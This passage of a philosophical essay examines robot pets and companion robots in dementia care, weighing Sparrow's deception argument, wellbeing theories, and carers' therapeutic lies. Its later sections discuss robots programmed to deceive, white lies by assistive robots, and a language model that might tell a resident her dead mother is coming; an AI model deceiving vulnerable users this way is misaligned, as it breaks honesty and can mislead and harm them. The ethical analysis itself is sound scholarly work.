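5. It is therefore wrong to design or make robot pets in a way that presupposes or encourages the delusion.

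Sparrow supports step 2 by asking what people get from real pets. Stroking an animal can lower blood pressure, and walking a dog leads to conversations with neighbours. But he thinks the deepest benefits come from parts of the relationship that are impossible with a robot. A dog needs its owner, which makes the owner feel wanted. It has its own point of view, so the two can share experiences, and it can suffer, so its owner can be kind or cruel to it.

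He concedes that a good enough robot could produce all the same feelings in its owner, but denies that the feelings would be worth having. In his view, love is valuable only when it has a suitable object. We don't think someone's life goes better because they are romantically in love with an animal, even if they enjoy it. He thinks a robot is a suitable object only for the kinds of feelings we might have for a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee.

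Most owners know that their pet is a robot, which seems to be a problem for step 3. Sparrow answers that nobody could love a pet without believing that it loves them back, so an owner who loves her robot as she would love a dog must subconsciously hold the false belief that it loves her, even if she denies it.

He considers the owners foolish rather than immoral, but blames people who design, sell or give a robot pet while intending or foreseeing the delusion. He thinks it is fine to give an elderly relative a robot as a toy, just as it is fine to give them a television or a spinning top. But if the relative starts treating it as a pet, the giver has done them a disservice, and has wronged them if the giver could have foreseen this.

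Four years later, he and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, returned to the subject in *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006). They rely less on the duty to see the world accurately and more on what people want. They argue that most of us want to have friends who care about us, "not merely to believe that we are loved and cared for". A false belief can't satisfy that want, so simulated care may make a person happier without making her better off. It may even make her worse off, because someone who doesn't understand her situation will find it harder to get what she wants. They also draw on Kant to argue that deceiving people, even for their own enjoyment, treats them as objects to be managed.

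Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people might enjoy a robot while having no illusions about it. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is better than no view but unlikely to improve anyone's life much or for long.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Whether a person can be happier without being better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, which lead to different conclusions about a case that Sætra (2020) describes in *First, They Came for the Old and Demented*. Reporters visiting a Norwegian care home filmed an old man who was convinced that Paro, a robot seal, was a real animal. When a reporter suggested that it wasn't, the man comforted the seal.

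According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go better. On this view, a man who enjoys a robot seal benefits from it, and the truth about the seal matters only if finding it out would hurt him.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes better when their desires come true. A man holding a robot seal presumably wants a warm weight on his lap, and he has one. He also seems to want the seal not to be upset, and nothing he does can bring that about, because there is nobody there to console. This matters to his welfare even if he can't reflect on truth and illusion. A hungry dog wants food, and falsely believing it had eaten would not give it what it wants.

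According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. The man gains pleasure but no companion, and he acquires a false belief.

| Resident | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that Paro is a machine and enjoys it | Better off | Better off, if she wanted comfort or fun | Better off, through pleasure and play |
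| Thinks that Paro is alive and is content | Better off | Mixed, since he gets comfort but cannot make the seal happy | Mixed, since he gains pleasure but no companion |
| Thinks that Paro is alive and worries about it | Worse off, if the worry outweighs the pleasure | Worse off, since he wants to help an animal and cannot | Worse off, unless the pleasure is large |

Theories of well-being disagree only about the man who is contented but mistaken. Sparrow and Sparrow are right that, on desire theories and objective-list theories, his happiness lacks something he would have with a real animal. Their further claim that the robot harms him needs more argument. Before the robot seal arrived, he had no desire about its feelings that could be frustrated. Most objective lists also count pleasure as a good, so his enjoyment still counts in the robot's favour. To show that he is worse off, Sparrow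 and Sparrow would have to argue that the false belief harms him more than the comfort benefits him, or that it displaces something better.

In some cases, comfort that rests on an illusion could keep people from getting what they want. A woman who believes that her robot cat keeps her company may not ask her son to visit. *Robot friends* (2016), an essay on a philosophy blog, therefore recommends treating felt loneliness and actual isolation as separate problems. A robot might relieve the woman's loneliness while leaving her as isolated as before, just as a painkiller relieves the pain of a broken wrist without mending it. The relief is a benefit, but it becomes dangerous if everyone then forgets about her isolation.

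### Measured pleasure and the experience machine

Sætra mainly worries that people who promote care robots have adopted hedonism without noticing. He thinks their case rests on two principles: carers should use any device that improves a patient's wellbeing, and society should improve the wellbeing of as many people as possible. If "wellbeing" means the pleasure that a researcher can observe or a patient can report, these harmless-sounding principles imply that nothing else about the patient's life matters.

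Care staff often reason in roughly this way. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, a study of care professionals' and managers' views, found that they thought more about how a robot affected residents' wellbeing than about whether it deceived them. They considered a realistic appearance an advantage. They also valued the conversations that the robots started, so their concern with wellbeing was not purely hedonistic. Sætra's worry applies more to the trials, at least if anyone treats their pleasure scores as a measure of how well residents' lives are going.

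To show where these principles lead, Sætra uses the experience machine, a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Imagine a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Would you plug in for life? Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons:

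- We want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any sort of person.
- The machine limits us to a world that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

If people would be right to refuse the experience machine, then something besides experience matters to how well a life goes, and hedonism is false. The argument also counts against any other view on which wellbeing depends only on a person's mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls such views mental statism.

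In his own version for care homes, Sparrow imagines connecting our grandparents to a machine that convinces them they are going to parties, ballroom dances and skiing trips while they lie in a drab room with hardly any visitors. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it. He adds that anyone who would accept it might as well give older people opiates instead of building robots.

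Philosophers have since tested whether people's refusal to plug in shows that they care about reality as much as Nozick supposed. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes a reversed scenario by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, in which a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a program in an experience machine and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If Nozick were right, nearly everyone should say yes. In De Brigard's surveys of students, only about half did when told nothing about their real life, and far fewer did when told that they were really in prison.

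De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still attributes the original refusals partly to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has, and partly to dislike of risk. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, also thinks bias distorts the answers, but he finds the same fault in the reversed scenario. He asked students to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither was the status quo. The share who chose the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version.

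These surveys weaken the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true. Many of the students still chose reality. Those who chose to stay in the machine may have wanted to keep their friends and families rather than their pleasures, which a desire theorist could easily accept. Some philosophers also object that trained judgement about such cases deserves more weight than the answers of first-year students.

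For robot pets, the variations are more useful than the original because they correspond to different decisions. A home considering giving a robot cat to someone who has never had one faces something like Nozick's choice. A carer whose resident already loves the cat and thinks it is alive faces De Brigard's, because correcting him would remove an illusion that has become part of his life. Both are choosing for somebody else, as Weijers's students were. So a person could consistently oppose both introducing a robot as a live animal and correcting a resident who has come to see it as one.

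The analogy is limited because Nozick's machine replaces a whole life, while a robot seal occupies part of an afternoon. The man in the Norwegian film still ate real meals and spoke to real people. Sætra argues that if a robot seal is acceptable for him, nothing stops us from giving robot carers to babies and finally plugging everybody in. This follows only if pleasure is the sole reason for allowing the seal. Someone who thinks pleasure is one good among several can accept the seal and still reject the machine, because the machine would take away the others. Sætra says he uses the slippery slope to expose the reasoning behind the two principles, and that it isn't his main objection.

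Sætra proposes limiting that reasoning with what Nozick called side constraints, which are individual rights that nobody may violate merely to increase total happiness. He includes a right not to be deceived. He also distinguishes full deception, in which a person believes the robot is alive, from partial deception, in which the person knows it isn't but responds as though it were. He thinks that someone who rejects all deception would have to oppose every social robot. But it's hard to see whose right is violated when a woman smiles at the purr of a cat she knows is a robot.

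### Whether the benefits depend on a mistake

Step 1 of Sparrow's argument, that a robot pet has no experiences, seems true of the machines now in care homes. Even under Danaher's ethical behaviourism, Paro would not qualify as a friend, because it does too little. Step 2 is much weaker, because some benefits of a robot pet depend on a mistake far more than others do.

Holding something warm and soft can comfort people whether or not they believe it is alive. The switched-off seal in the Australian trial weakly suggests that some of Paro's calming effect comes from this. Talking to other people about the robot, or about a dog one used to own, doesn't require a false belief either, and Sparrow himself lists new conversations among the few benefits of a pet that a robot could really provide. Feeling needed by a robot does require a false belief. A man who gets up in the morning because he believes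 his robot cat is hungry would lose that benefit if he learned that it wasn't.

That leaves affection, where Sparrow relies on the claim that we can love only what we believe loves us back. The claim is doubtful even when no robots are involved. People love relatives who have died, and a widow who says goodnight to a photograph doesn't think it can hear her.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares affection for robots with our feelings about fiction. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), draws on a puzzle known as the paradox of fiction. Each of the following claims looks plausible, but they can't all be true:

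- We feel genuine emotions about fictional characters.
- We don't believe that those characters exist.
- We can feel genuine emotions only about what we believe exists.

Many philosophers think we can feel for something without being deluded about whether it is real. We pity Anna Karenina, for example, while knowing that Tolstoy made her up. If they are right, a person can feel real tenderness towards a robot seal without believing, even subconsciously, that it is alive. Rodogno concludes that such relations need not involve sentimentality, and argues that if they did, it would not be the kind of sentimentality that is a vice.

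Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, similarly describes a social robot as a tool with a fictional character laid over it. The owner's fondness for the character may help the tool do its job, but it doesn't imply that the robot deserves moral consideration. Sharkey and Wood describe a case that fits this model. Sharkey watched a man with dementia enjoy Paro and talk about pets he had owned. The man then told the seal that "whoever made you was very clever".

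Gengen Kusano's *A Fiction-Theoretic Approach to the Ethics of Social Robots*, a Japanese paper that builds on Rodogno, accepts the comparison with fiction but argues that make-believe misdescribes how people relate to robots. The objection has some force, because a reader decides to go along with a novel, whereas many people smile at Paro before deciding anything.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the term "alief" for an automatic response to how something seems, which can persist when a person knows better. Someone may tremble on a glass walkway high above a canyon even though she believes it will hold her, or she wouldn't have stepped onto it. Similarly, a person may feel fond of a purring robot cat while fully believing that it is a machine. Sparrow would attribute a subconscious false belief to her. But unless he can say what would count as evidence that she lacks this belief, he seems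 to treat her affection as proof of it, and he would be assuming what he needs to show.

Sparrow could retreat to the claim that affection for a robot is worthless because a robot is an unsuitable object for it, whether or not anyone is mistaken. Some philosophers share that intuition. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, report Aimee van Wynsberghe's view that a robot can't truly reciprocate, so a relationship that depends on its seeming to do so is founded on deception. Prescott, by contrast, thinks something could be both a tool and a companion. But even if Sparrow is right that the relationship has no value as a friendship, an hour of it may still be pleasant, just as people enjoy spending far longer on novels and football teams that can't return their affection.

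The comparison with fiction covers only people who know, at some level, that they are dealing with a fiction. Some residents play along knowingly. The man in the Norwegian film apparently did not, and for him steps 2 and 3 may be accurate. Rodogno still worries that if artificial companions became widespread, people could lose valuable ways of living that help to define who they are. Keeping a real dog may be one of these. A home that bought robot cats and then stopped visits from live ones would take something away from residents who had always kept animals, even if none of them was deceived.

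### The duty to see the world accurately

Step 4 holds only if our duty to see the world accurately is strong enough to make an affectionate mistake about a robot wrong. Sparrow calls this duty weak and notes that some self-deception helps people, since those who overestimate their abilities tend to perform better. But he thinks the duty still applies when a delusion leads us to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.

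The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to Robert Sparrow in *Robots and reality* (2012). Blackford agrees that a life spent in ignorance of important truths has something seriously wrong with it, and that seeking the truth is a virtue. But he thinks this virtue allows exceptions. People indulge in small sentimental errors every day, and he would consider being a bit soft about a robot dog a fairly harmless example in someone who is generally honest and realistic.

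This seems a good answer when the owner's mistake affects little else. Sparrow's duty is stronger when other decisions depend on the error, for example if a woman turned down a place near her daughter because she thought her robot cat couldn't cope with the move. The harm depends on what the owner does because of the false belief, which with a robot pet is usually very little.

A simpler objection, which applies to many people with dementia, is that on the usual view nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. Someone who can't retain the fact that the seal is a robot therefore doesn't fail in a duty when he comforts it. Calling him sentimental would also be unfair, since sentimentality suggests that a person could see the truth and prefers not to.

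Designers can't be encouraging him to breach a duty he doesn't have, so Sparrow would need another reason to condemn them. He could find one in his later paper with Linda Sparrow, where the wrong is manipulating the person or leaving his real interests unmet. The charge of manipulation fits a company or carer who sets out to make him believe that the robot is alive. It fits less well if they told him the truth and he forgot it, although they may well have foreseen that he would.

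Foreseeing a bad effect is, on its own, a weak reason to blame someone. A doctor who prescribes morphine knows it will make the patient drowsy, but wrongs nobody if the relief is worth it. Whether a designer wrongs a resident by foreseeably causing him to hold a false belief therefore also depends largely on how bad that belief is for his wellbeing. A careful designer can at least reduce the risk. *Robot friends* recommends robots that are unlikely to fool people and names Paro as a good example because few of us ever meet a seal, although Paro did fool the man in the film.

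### Behaving as if it cares

Wachsmuth, a German researcher who builds artificial agents, argues in *Robots Like Me* (2018) that care can do someone good without being sincere. Doctors and nurses learn to keep an emotional distance from their patients to protect themselves, and their patients still benefit. Like Danaher, he adds that nobody can observe another person's feelings. He concludes that it may be enough for a robot to behave as if it cares.

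The comparison between Paro and a detached nurse is only partly convincing. The nurse may feel little, but she usually wants her patient to recover, and she can notice and respond if he goes pale or stops eating. Paro can do neither. It imitates the affectionate part of care, where sincerity seems to matter most. A resident probably wouldn't mind learning that his nurse was tired and distracted while she dressed his wound, but he would be hurt to learn that a friend had only pretended to like him.

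Wachsmuth's most persuasive examples involve practical help. One 75-year-old told him that she might prefer a feeding robot to a nurse because she could decide when the spoon came. His aunt, bedridden in a nursing home at 92, felt that she had lost her dignity because she had to wait for someone to change her. A machine could help with these tasks without simulating feelings, so these cases don't support the illusion of caring, but they do suggest that some older people would choose a robot knowing what it is.

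Sparrow and Sparrow would accept such a choice if it were made by a representative group of older people, who would have time and access to experts on both sides before voting on the use of robots in care. The alternatives should include more human care, so that nobody has to choose between a robot and nothing. They expect the group would reject most proposed uses. A 2012 survey cited by Wachsmuth gives them some support, since 60% of more than 26,000 people in 27 EU countries said that robots should be banned from the care of children, older people and disabled people. But the survey asked adults of all ages for a quick opinion, and robots have changed a great deal since.

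Sharkey and Wood defend Paro with the capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed as an account of social justice. Nussbaum lists ten things that everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be, up to some minimum level. She emphasizes opportunity because a man who is fasting and a man who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat if he wanted to.

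People with dementia have often lost many of these opportunities, and Sharkey and Wood argue that Paro can restore some of them. It gives others a reason to come over and talk, which supports what Nussbaum calls affiliation. It also offers a chance to play, something to become attached to, and perhaps better health. Koh and colleagues make a similar case for cheap robot cats and dogs, though they want carers to introduce the pets as robots.

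This approach avoids much of Sparrow's argument, because talking and playing don't require a false belief. Nussbaum's list also includes attachments to things as well as people, so fondness for a robot can count even if the robot feels nothing. But the list includes living in relation to animals and the natural world too, and a robot cat doesn't provide that. The approach also gives little support to placing a robot on the lap of someone who can't push it away, because this gives her an activity without giving her a choice.

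Sharkey and Wood also warn of humiliation. A neglected resident whose home offers nothing else to do might feel humiliated by playing with the seal, or a badly trained care worker might make fun of her. They conclude that Paro's likely benefits justify these risks for now. They wrote in 2014, before the large Australian trial showed that the benefits were modest, but the risks they describe depend mostly on how staff behave.

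### Mild and severe dementia

A woman with mild dementia can usually understand that her robot cat is a machine and still enjoy it. Steps 2 and 3 of Sparrow's argument fail for her. She doesn't need a delusion to like the fur or laugh when the cat rolls over. The duty in step 4 applies to her, since she can check what she believes, but she probably isn't breaching it. If she begins to think that the cat loves her, the mistake could harm her more than it would someone further into the illness. She still decides whom to phone, where to live and how to spend her money, and she would want to base those decisions on what is true.

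In severe dementia, by contrast, some people do seem to take the robot for an animal, and part of their comfort may depend on that belief. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore more plausible, although the pleasure of holding something soft still doesn't depend on the illusion. Step 4 fails because these people can't correct the mistake. Sparrow's argument requires someone who is both deluded and obliged not to be, and such a person is hard to find. Someone with moderate dementia comes closest, as she may recognise in the morning that the robot is a machine and worry about feeding it by evening. But a duty she can fulfil only some of the time is a poor basis for condemning the robot's manufacturer.

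The argument from interests holds up better. If a man with severe dementia wants the robot seal to be happy, his wish goes unmet whether or not he could ever understand why. But pleasure and relief from distress make up a larger share of the goods still open to him, so an objective list theorist should give them more weight. Leaving aside the wishes he had before he became ill, an hour of contentment with Paro is probably good for him on balance, unless he could have had the same comfort without the false belief, or a visitor instead of the robot. Step 5 therefore holds for him only in a narrower form, which is that it is wrong to encourage the belief that the seal is alive when a soft toy or a truthful introduction would have comforted him just as well.

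The illusion can also fail to benefit people when judged by pleasure alone. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh describes people who thought their robot pets had died when the batteries ran out. If they had known the pets were machines, they would have realized that the batteries needed replacing.

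## Comforting falsehoods from carers and from robots

People who look after someone with dementia often tell comforting untruths. For example, a care worker might calm a crying widow by telling her that her husband is at work. Defenders of companion robots argue that a robot cat she mistakes for a live one is no worse. The comparison supports their argument only if carers are right to say such things and the reasons that excuse a carer also apply to a machine.

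### When a carer may lie

A therapeutic lie is an untruth told to a person with dementia to spare them distress or to make care possible. The Newcastle model, a British approach to dementia care that Redmalm and colleagues describe, distinguishes it from manipulative lying, which keeps people passive and easy to manage. The same words may be used for either kind of lie. For example, a care worker might tell a man that visitors are coming either to cheer him up or just to get him to take a shower.

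Few writers recommend lying as a first response. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 2021 for a presumption against deception that a person's distress can override. Alzheimers New Zealand's *When someone asks for mum* gives carers a ranked list of options called the Truth-Lies Axis. They start as near the top as they can and move down only if the truth is causing distress:

1. Tell the whole truth.
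2. Look for another meaning in what the person is asking.
3. Distract them, kindly, with another topic or activity.
4. Go along with their reality.
5. Say something you know is untrue, as a last resort and only to avoid real harm.

Distracting someone who is grieving can also be unkind if it only changes the subject. Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* (2019) recommends acknowledging the person's feelings before moving them on to something they enjoy.

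Carter (2020), in *Ethical Deception?*, argues that deceiving a person with dementia is sometimes a duty. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lie can be wrong even when it achieves what honesty is supposed to achieve. A doctor who pretends that a smoker's sore throat could be cancer, to make him quit, still wrongs him.
2. What wrongs him is being treated as someone who can't act on accurate information.
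3. Some people with dementia hold false beliefs that nobody can talk them out of, and they really can't act on the correct information.
4. Insisting on the truth therefore fails to respect them as the people they are.

Carter recommends that carers try omission first, then distraction, and only then answers that fit what the person believes. In Carter's example, Nicholas lives in a locked dementia unit and wants to go home to his wife, who is dead. With enough staff, a carer could take him to visit his old house and not mention her death. Otherwise, the carer could offer tea and ask about his family. If that failed, the carer might say that no buses are running.

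The third premise needs checking each time, because someone who can't take in a fact at six in the evening may be able to the next morning. Even if correcting Nicholas is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that lying to him is respectful. Carter partly accepts this, warning that a carer who tells Nicholas his wife is alive will then seem to be keeping him from her.

The best-known rules for paid staff come from the psychologist Ian James and colleagues. Under the version in FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, a lie must be in the person's best interests, and staff should assess the person's mental capacity beforehand and talk to the family. Each home should also agree on what counts as a lie. Staff can't do all this in the seconds between a resident's question and the answer, so the rules can work only if staff prepare for questions they expect to hear again.

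### Six kinds of untruth

*An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes six types of lie that hospital staff told people with moderate to severe dementia. The lead researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two wards in north-east England and wrote down what staff said to these patients. The researchers counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie.

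| Type | What the carer does | Example from the wards |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant lie | States something false as a fact | Offers paracetamol as "a little drink" |
| Avoidance | Dodges or delays the truth | Tells a widower she hasn't seen his wife but will let him know |
| Familiarity | Uses a name or title that is no longer accurate | Calls a retired ship's officer "Boss" |
| Props | Gives an object a false meaning | Hands fake money to a man who is shouting for his money |
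| Banter | Trades untruths that both people recognise | Calls elderly patients "lovely young ladies" |
| Going along with | Accepts the person's version of events | Promises tea to a barrister friend whom a patient says she is expecting |

The props included soft toys that staff treated as live animals, which is a close precedent for presenting a robot pet as alive. Staff had written most uses of props into patients' care plans, and Murray and colleagues report consistently good reactions. These findings are better evidence for robot pets than a comparison with lies in general. But a robot cat, unlike fake money, keeps meowing after the nurse has left the room.

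In November 2026 Dementia Community published *A practical guide to lying for care staff*, in which Jane Murray and three colleagues turned the research into advice. Under the guide, staff tell the truth by default but may tell a compassionate lie when the truth would cause harm and the person doesn't know they are being misled. Staff then use a tool called the Lie ARM, or Affective Reflective Model, to think about why they lied, how they told the lie and what happened next.

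Two nurses from the 2024 study illustrate what the tool is meant to detect. One was irritable and wanted to finish her medication round. She told a patient that the patient's daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers, and the patient later spat them out. The other nurse was warm and gentle when she presented paracetamol as a drink, and her patient swallowed it. Murray and colleagues conclude that lies work when the teller is trying to meet the patient's needs, sounds sincere and responds to what the patient feels.

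That tells staff how to lie effectively, but not when they may lie. The brusque nurse's patient at least knew she was being given tablets, and she refused them. The kind nurse's patient had no chance to refuse, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that giving medicine covertly raises its own ethical problems. The same researcher judged both the nurses' motives and the patients' reactions, so a lie that went well may have seemed better intentioned than it was.

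### How often staff lie

In surveys, nearly all care staff admit to lying. Redmalm and colleagues cite a 2006 British survey by James and others in which only 1.8% of nursing home staff said they never lied and 93.3% saw advantages in lying. In an Italian study of nurses, one in ten said they never lied.

Senior clinicians lie as well. *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (Culley, Barber and colleagues, 2013) reports answers from about 29 British psychiatrists. Twenty had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they thought it was in that person's best interests, and 19 had approved of carers doing so. Only 15 thought the available guidelines were an ethical guide to practice. A survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, *Therapeutic lying*, found that most had also used therapeutic lies. Their reasons included calming patients and overcoming refusals of food or medicine, but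 also stopping people from leaving the building.

Murray and colleagues recorded 250 untruths in 338 hours, or about one every 80 minutes. The count includes jokes and endearments such as "pet", and one observer can't hear everything that happens on a ward, so this isn't a rate of lying in the ordinary sense. The study included only the 63 staff whom the researcher had observed telling an untruth, so it can't show how many staff were always honest.

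Its more useful finding is that staff often lied almost automatically. Surveys miss these lies because people can't report what they don't notice. None of the blatant lies was in a care plan. A pharmacist promised a patient who was asking for help to return in two minutes, then left the ward and didn't come back. Such a lie is hard to call therapeutic. Carers' everyday practice includes lies like this as well as kind ones, and anyone who defends deceptive robots by appealing to that practice has to account for both.

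Much of this research also comes from the same group of researchers. James co-wrote the guidelines, the ward study and the new guide, and worked on the surveys in Britain, so the broad agreement among these publications that lying can be good care is less independent than their number suggests.

### What people with dementia say about it

Day, James and colleagues (2011) interviewed people with dementia individually, in two rounds, for *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* The interviewees accepted lies told in a person's best interest. Whether a lie met that standard depended partly on the carer's motive and on whether the person would be aware of the lie.

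Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *Telling 'a good' or 'white lie'*, held three focus groups with 14 people with memory problems, not all of whom had a dementia diagnosis, and three with 18 unpaid carers. All lived in the Republic of Ireland or Northern Ireland. Some of those with memory problems rejected every lie at first, but softened when discussing someone who would suffer from the truth and soon forget it. Most could accept a "small lie" if the person telling it meant well, knew the individual, and lied only to spare distress. The lie was unacceptable if the individual was likely to realise.

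They wanted to be told the truth themselves while they could still understand it. One person said that, "at the stage that I'm at", they would appreciate being told about a death. Others said the idea of being lied to made them feel more vulnerable and less in control.

Casey and colleagues suggest that people may accept lying to those with severe dementia because they fear the condition and distance themselves from anyone who has it. That is possible, but people who had thought carefully about what they would want later on could give the same answers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and people with severe dementia couldn't take part in this kind of discussion. The findings do suggest asking people early, as several participants recommended, while they can still say which lies they would mind.

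Neither study was about robots. Wang and colleagues point out that judgements about deception in dementia care come mostly from carers and researchers, and want discussion of robots to start from the preferences of people with dementia.

### Whether the permission extends to machines

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, start from the fact that carers sometimes deceive people, so a robot that fully imitated a carer would have to deceive them too. In their examples, carers tell a resident that a dead parent will come tomorrow, or show someone photographs to distract them during a wash. In Norwegian nursing homes, researchers also saw staff seat residents in chairs too deep and low to get out of, and threaten to send them back to their rooms.

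Cox and colleagues do not decide whether robots should use any of these techniques, but they note that staff resort to some of them because there are too few carers. This weakens the analogy considerably, because the shortage that excuses an overworked nurse does not excuse robots that are supposed to relieve it.

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi are more favourable to comforting falsehoods in their review of research on human-robot interaction, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*. They suggest that an assistive robot could withhold information, or even tell white lies, to protect someone's psychological stability. In the 16 studies they found, researchers programmed robots to deceive people and measured the effects, which ranged from lost trust to better engagement and performance. They also argue that a robot can't strictly deceive anyone, because it is an instrument and its developers are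 responsible for the consequences.

Carers' first justification for lying is that they know the person well. One carer in Casey and colleagues' focus groups could explain a brother's absence only by saying he was working, because the woman she cared for believed he was "not allowed to be enjoying himself". A talking companion could store a detail like that and use it. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), a participant said the robot should know whether someone prefers to be told or asked. After months of conversation, a companion might hold more information about its owner than an agency nurse has on a first shift. Carers have the advantage in knowing the person today, but they may not keep it.

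Knowing someone's history is easier than judging what she can bear at this moment. Another carer described a relative who had a sense that somebody had died but couldn't quite remember it, so a made-up story wouldn't have helped. A nurse can start to answer, see the patient's expression and change the answer. Cox and colleagues ask how a robot would tell such cases apart, and how it would recognise a person who should hear the truth. Caregivers in the *Stakeholder Insights* study welcomed simple assistance from robots but didn't expect them to replace human decisions when the risks were higher.

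A manager can ask a nurse why she lied, and she may have to defend the lie because most professional codes forbid lying. With a robot, the question goes to the company that wrote its instructions. Cox and colleagues expect that one company controlling many robots would face more litigation or need stricter oversight. A robot's untruths are easier to review if it records its conversations, because a reviewer can read every one, whereas Murray and colleagues had to spend four months listening on wards. However, the record would also be a full transcript of someone's private distress.

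A badly chosen rule in software would repeat a mistake wherever the robot is in use, whereas a nurse who misjudges a lie hurts one patient on one evening. Therapeutic lies can also lose their effect with use, so the robot would need to invent new ones, and Cox and colleagues doubt whether people would accept giving it that freedom. A robot can also reassure a woman forty times in a night without tiring, and unless it alerts someone, nobody will learn that she spent the night looking for her mother.

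The people Casey and colleagues spoke to cared most about the intention behind a lie, and the new guide for staff likewise puts the person's benefit above the carer's convenience. Nurses who lie to finish a medication round fail this test too. But a company that earns more when people stay attached to its product has a constant financial reason to prefer comforting falsehoods, including ones that nobody needs. For example, the Hyodol doll's claim to have waited all day doesn't spare anyone distress that the truth would cause. A company could show good faith by checking whether an untruth calmed people and dropping it if it only lengthened conversations.

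### A resident asks for her mother

The guide by Murray's team opens with Sandra, a woman in her eighties on a dementia unit. It is early evening and she keeps asking for her mother, who died forty years ago. A healthcare assistant doesn't know what to say.

Suppose a nurse who knows Sandra takes over. Telling Sandra the truth may be less cruel than it sounds. One of the Irish carers said their mother now takes such news calmly, with perhaps a moment of "oh dear, I must have forgotten that". Another carer's mother grieved again when told her husband was dead. The nurse can find out from the family, or from last week's notes, which reaction Sandra is more likely to have. She can also ask Sandra what her mother was like, which takes the question seriously without requiring a false statement. Redmalm and colleagues cite a hospital study in which such middle-ground replies managed distress and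 supported patients' social selves.

If Sandra is still frantic, the nurse might say that her mother is at home. On one of the wards in the 2024 study, a healthcare assistant told a patient this, confidently and kindly. The patient asked if the assistant was sure, said "Oh" and didn't ask again. A patient who hears that her mother is at home may instead want to go there, but a nurse would be around to deal with that.

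One advantage of a robot cat is that it can't say anything about Sandra's mother. If a carer puts it on her lap and tells her it's a robot, it can distract her without anyone lying. Sandra may come to think the cat is alive, but that mistake is less serious than a false promise about her mother. The cat can't acknowledge that she misses her mother, though. Someone has to do that before handing it over, or they are just brushing her off.

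The problem is hardest for a talking companion, because Sandra has asked it a question and expects a reply. If it says "Your mother died forty years ago," she hears the news with nobody beside her. "She'll be here soon" is a lie about the outside world, which Danaher would call external state deception, and it could lead Sandra to wait at the front door. The software may also have no record of the death. A language model could repeat the question's assumption that her mother is alive and reply that she must be on her way, without anyone having decided to deceive Sandra.

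The company therefore has to decide beforehand how far down the Truth-Lies Axis its machine may go. A defensible rule would have the companion ask about the mother, never state that she is alive, and call a person if Sandra stays upset. This still leaves out the mother's death, but Carter would try omission first, and it does much less damage than a lie if Sandra remembers the funeral. The rule gives no good answer if Sandra asks outright whether her mother is dead. At three in the morning, with no carer awake to call, the companion might have to say that it can't answer that and offer to ring her daughter. This may comfort her less than a lie would, but it can't set her looking for her mother.

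### The staff who keep up the fiction

A robot pet adds to the untruths that staff have to manage. Redmalm and colleagues describe this work as emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a paid job. In her study of flight attendants, Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which people put on an expression, from deep acting, in which they try to feel what the job requires. Many of the Swedish care workers seem to have done deep acting. One said, "They are real cats and dogs to us too", explaining that the robots had to be real to staff if they were real to the residents.

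One resident took her robot dog everywhere, and an assistant nurse expected "chaos" if anyone took it away. When it got dirty, staff temporarily swapped it for the home's shared, identical dog, and they replaced it twice when it broke. According to Redmalm and colleagues, the staff never told an outright lie about this. They behaved as if nothing had happened, which must have misled her just as well, though a rule against only false statements would have allowed it.

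Staff have to maintain such fictions together. They agreed to refer to a shared robot as one resident's own, and some robots were given a history of how they had come to the home. When a woman who had grown very attached to a robot cat died, the cat "joined her on her final journey", as an assistant nurse put it. Redmalm and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared pretence meant something to staff as well. They draw on a study of neonatal nurses who found emotional work rewarding when it matched their own values, and suggest that letting a resident enjoy her "cat" can be a gift of this kind, which a lie told to save time would not be.

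The interviews support that reading for staff who like the robots. They don't measure how tiring the work is, and staff who found the work false or childish may have said less about it. The researchers also sometimes answered supportively when residents praised their pets, and realised only later that they had helped to confirm the belief.

The work also gives little reason to expect robot pets to comfort people by themselves. Swedish staff said that most of the robots would go unused without their help, since usually only residents who had "adopted" one picked it up unprompted. Felding and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *The Woman with the Dog*, a study in Denmark, that pet robots need care and tinkering from people before they become part of life in a nursing home.

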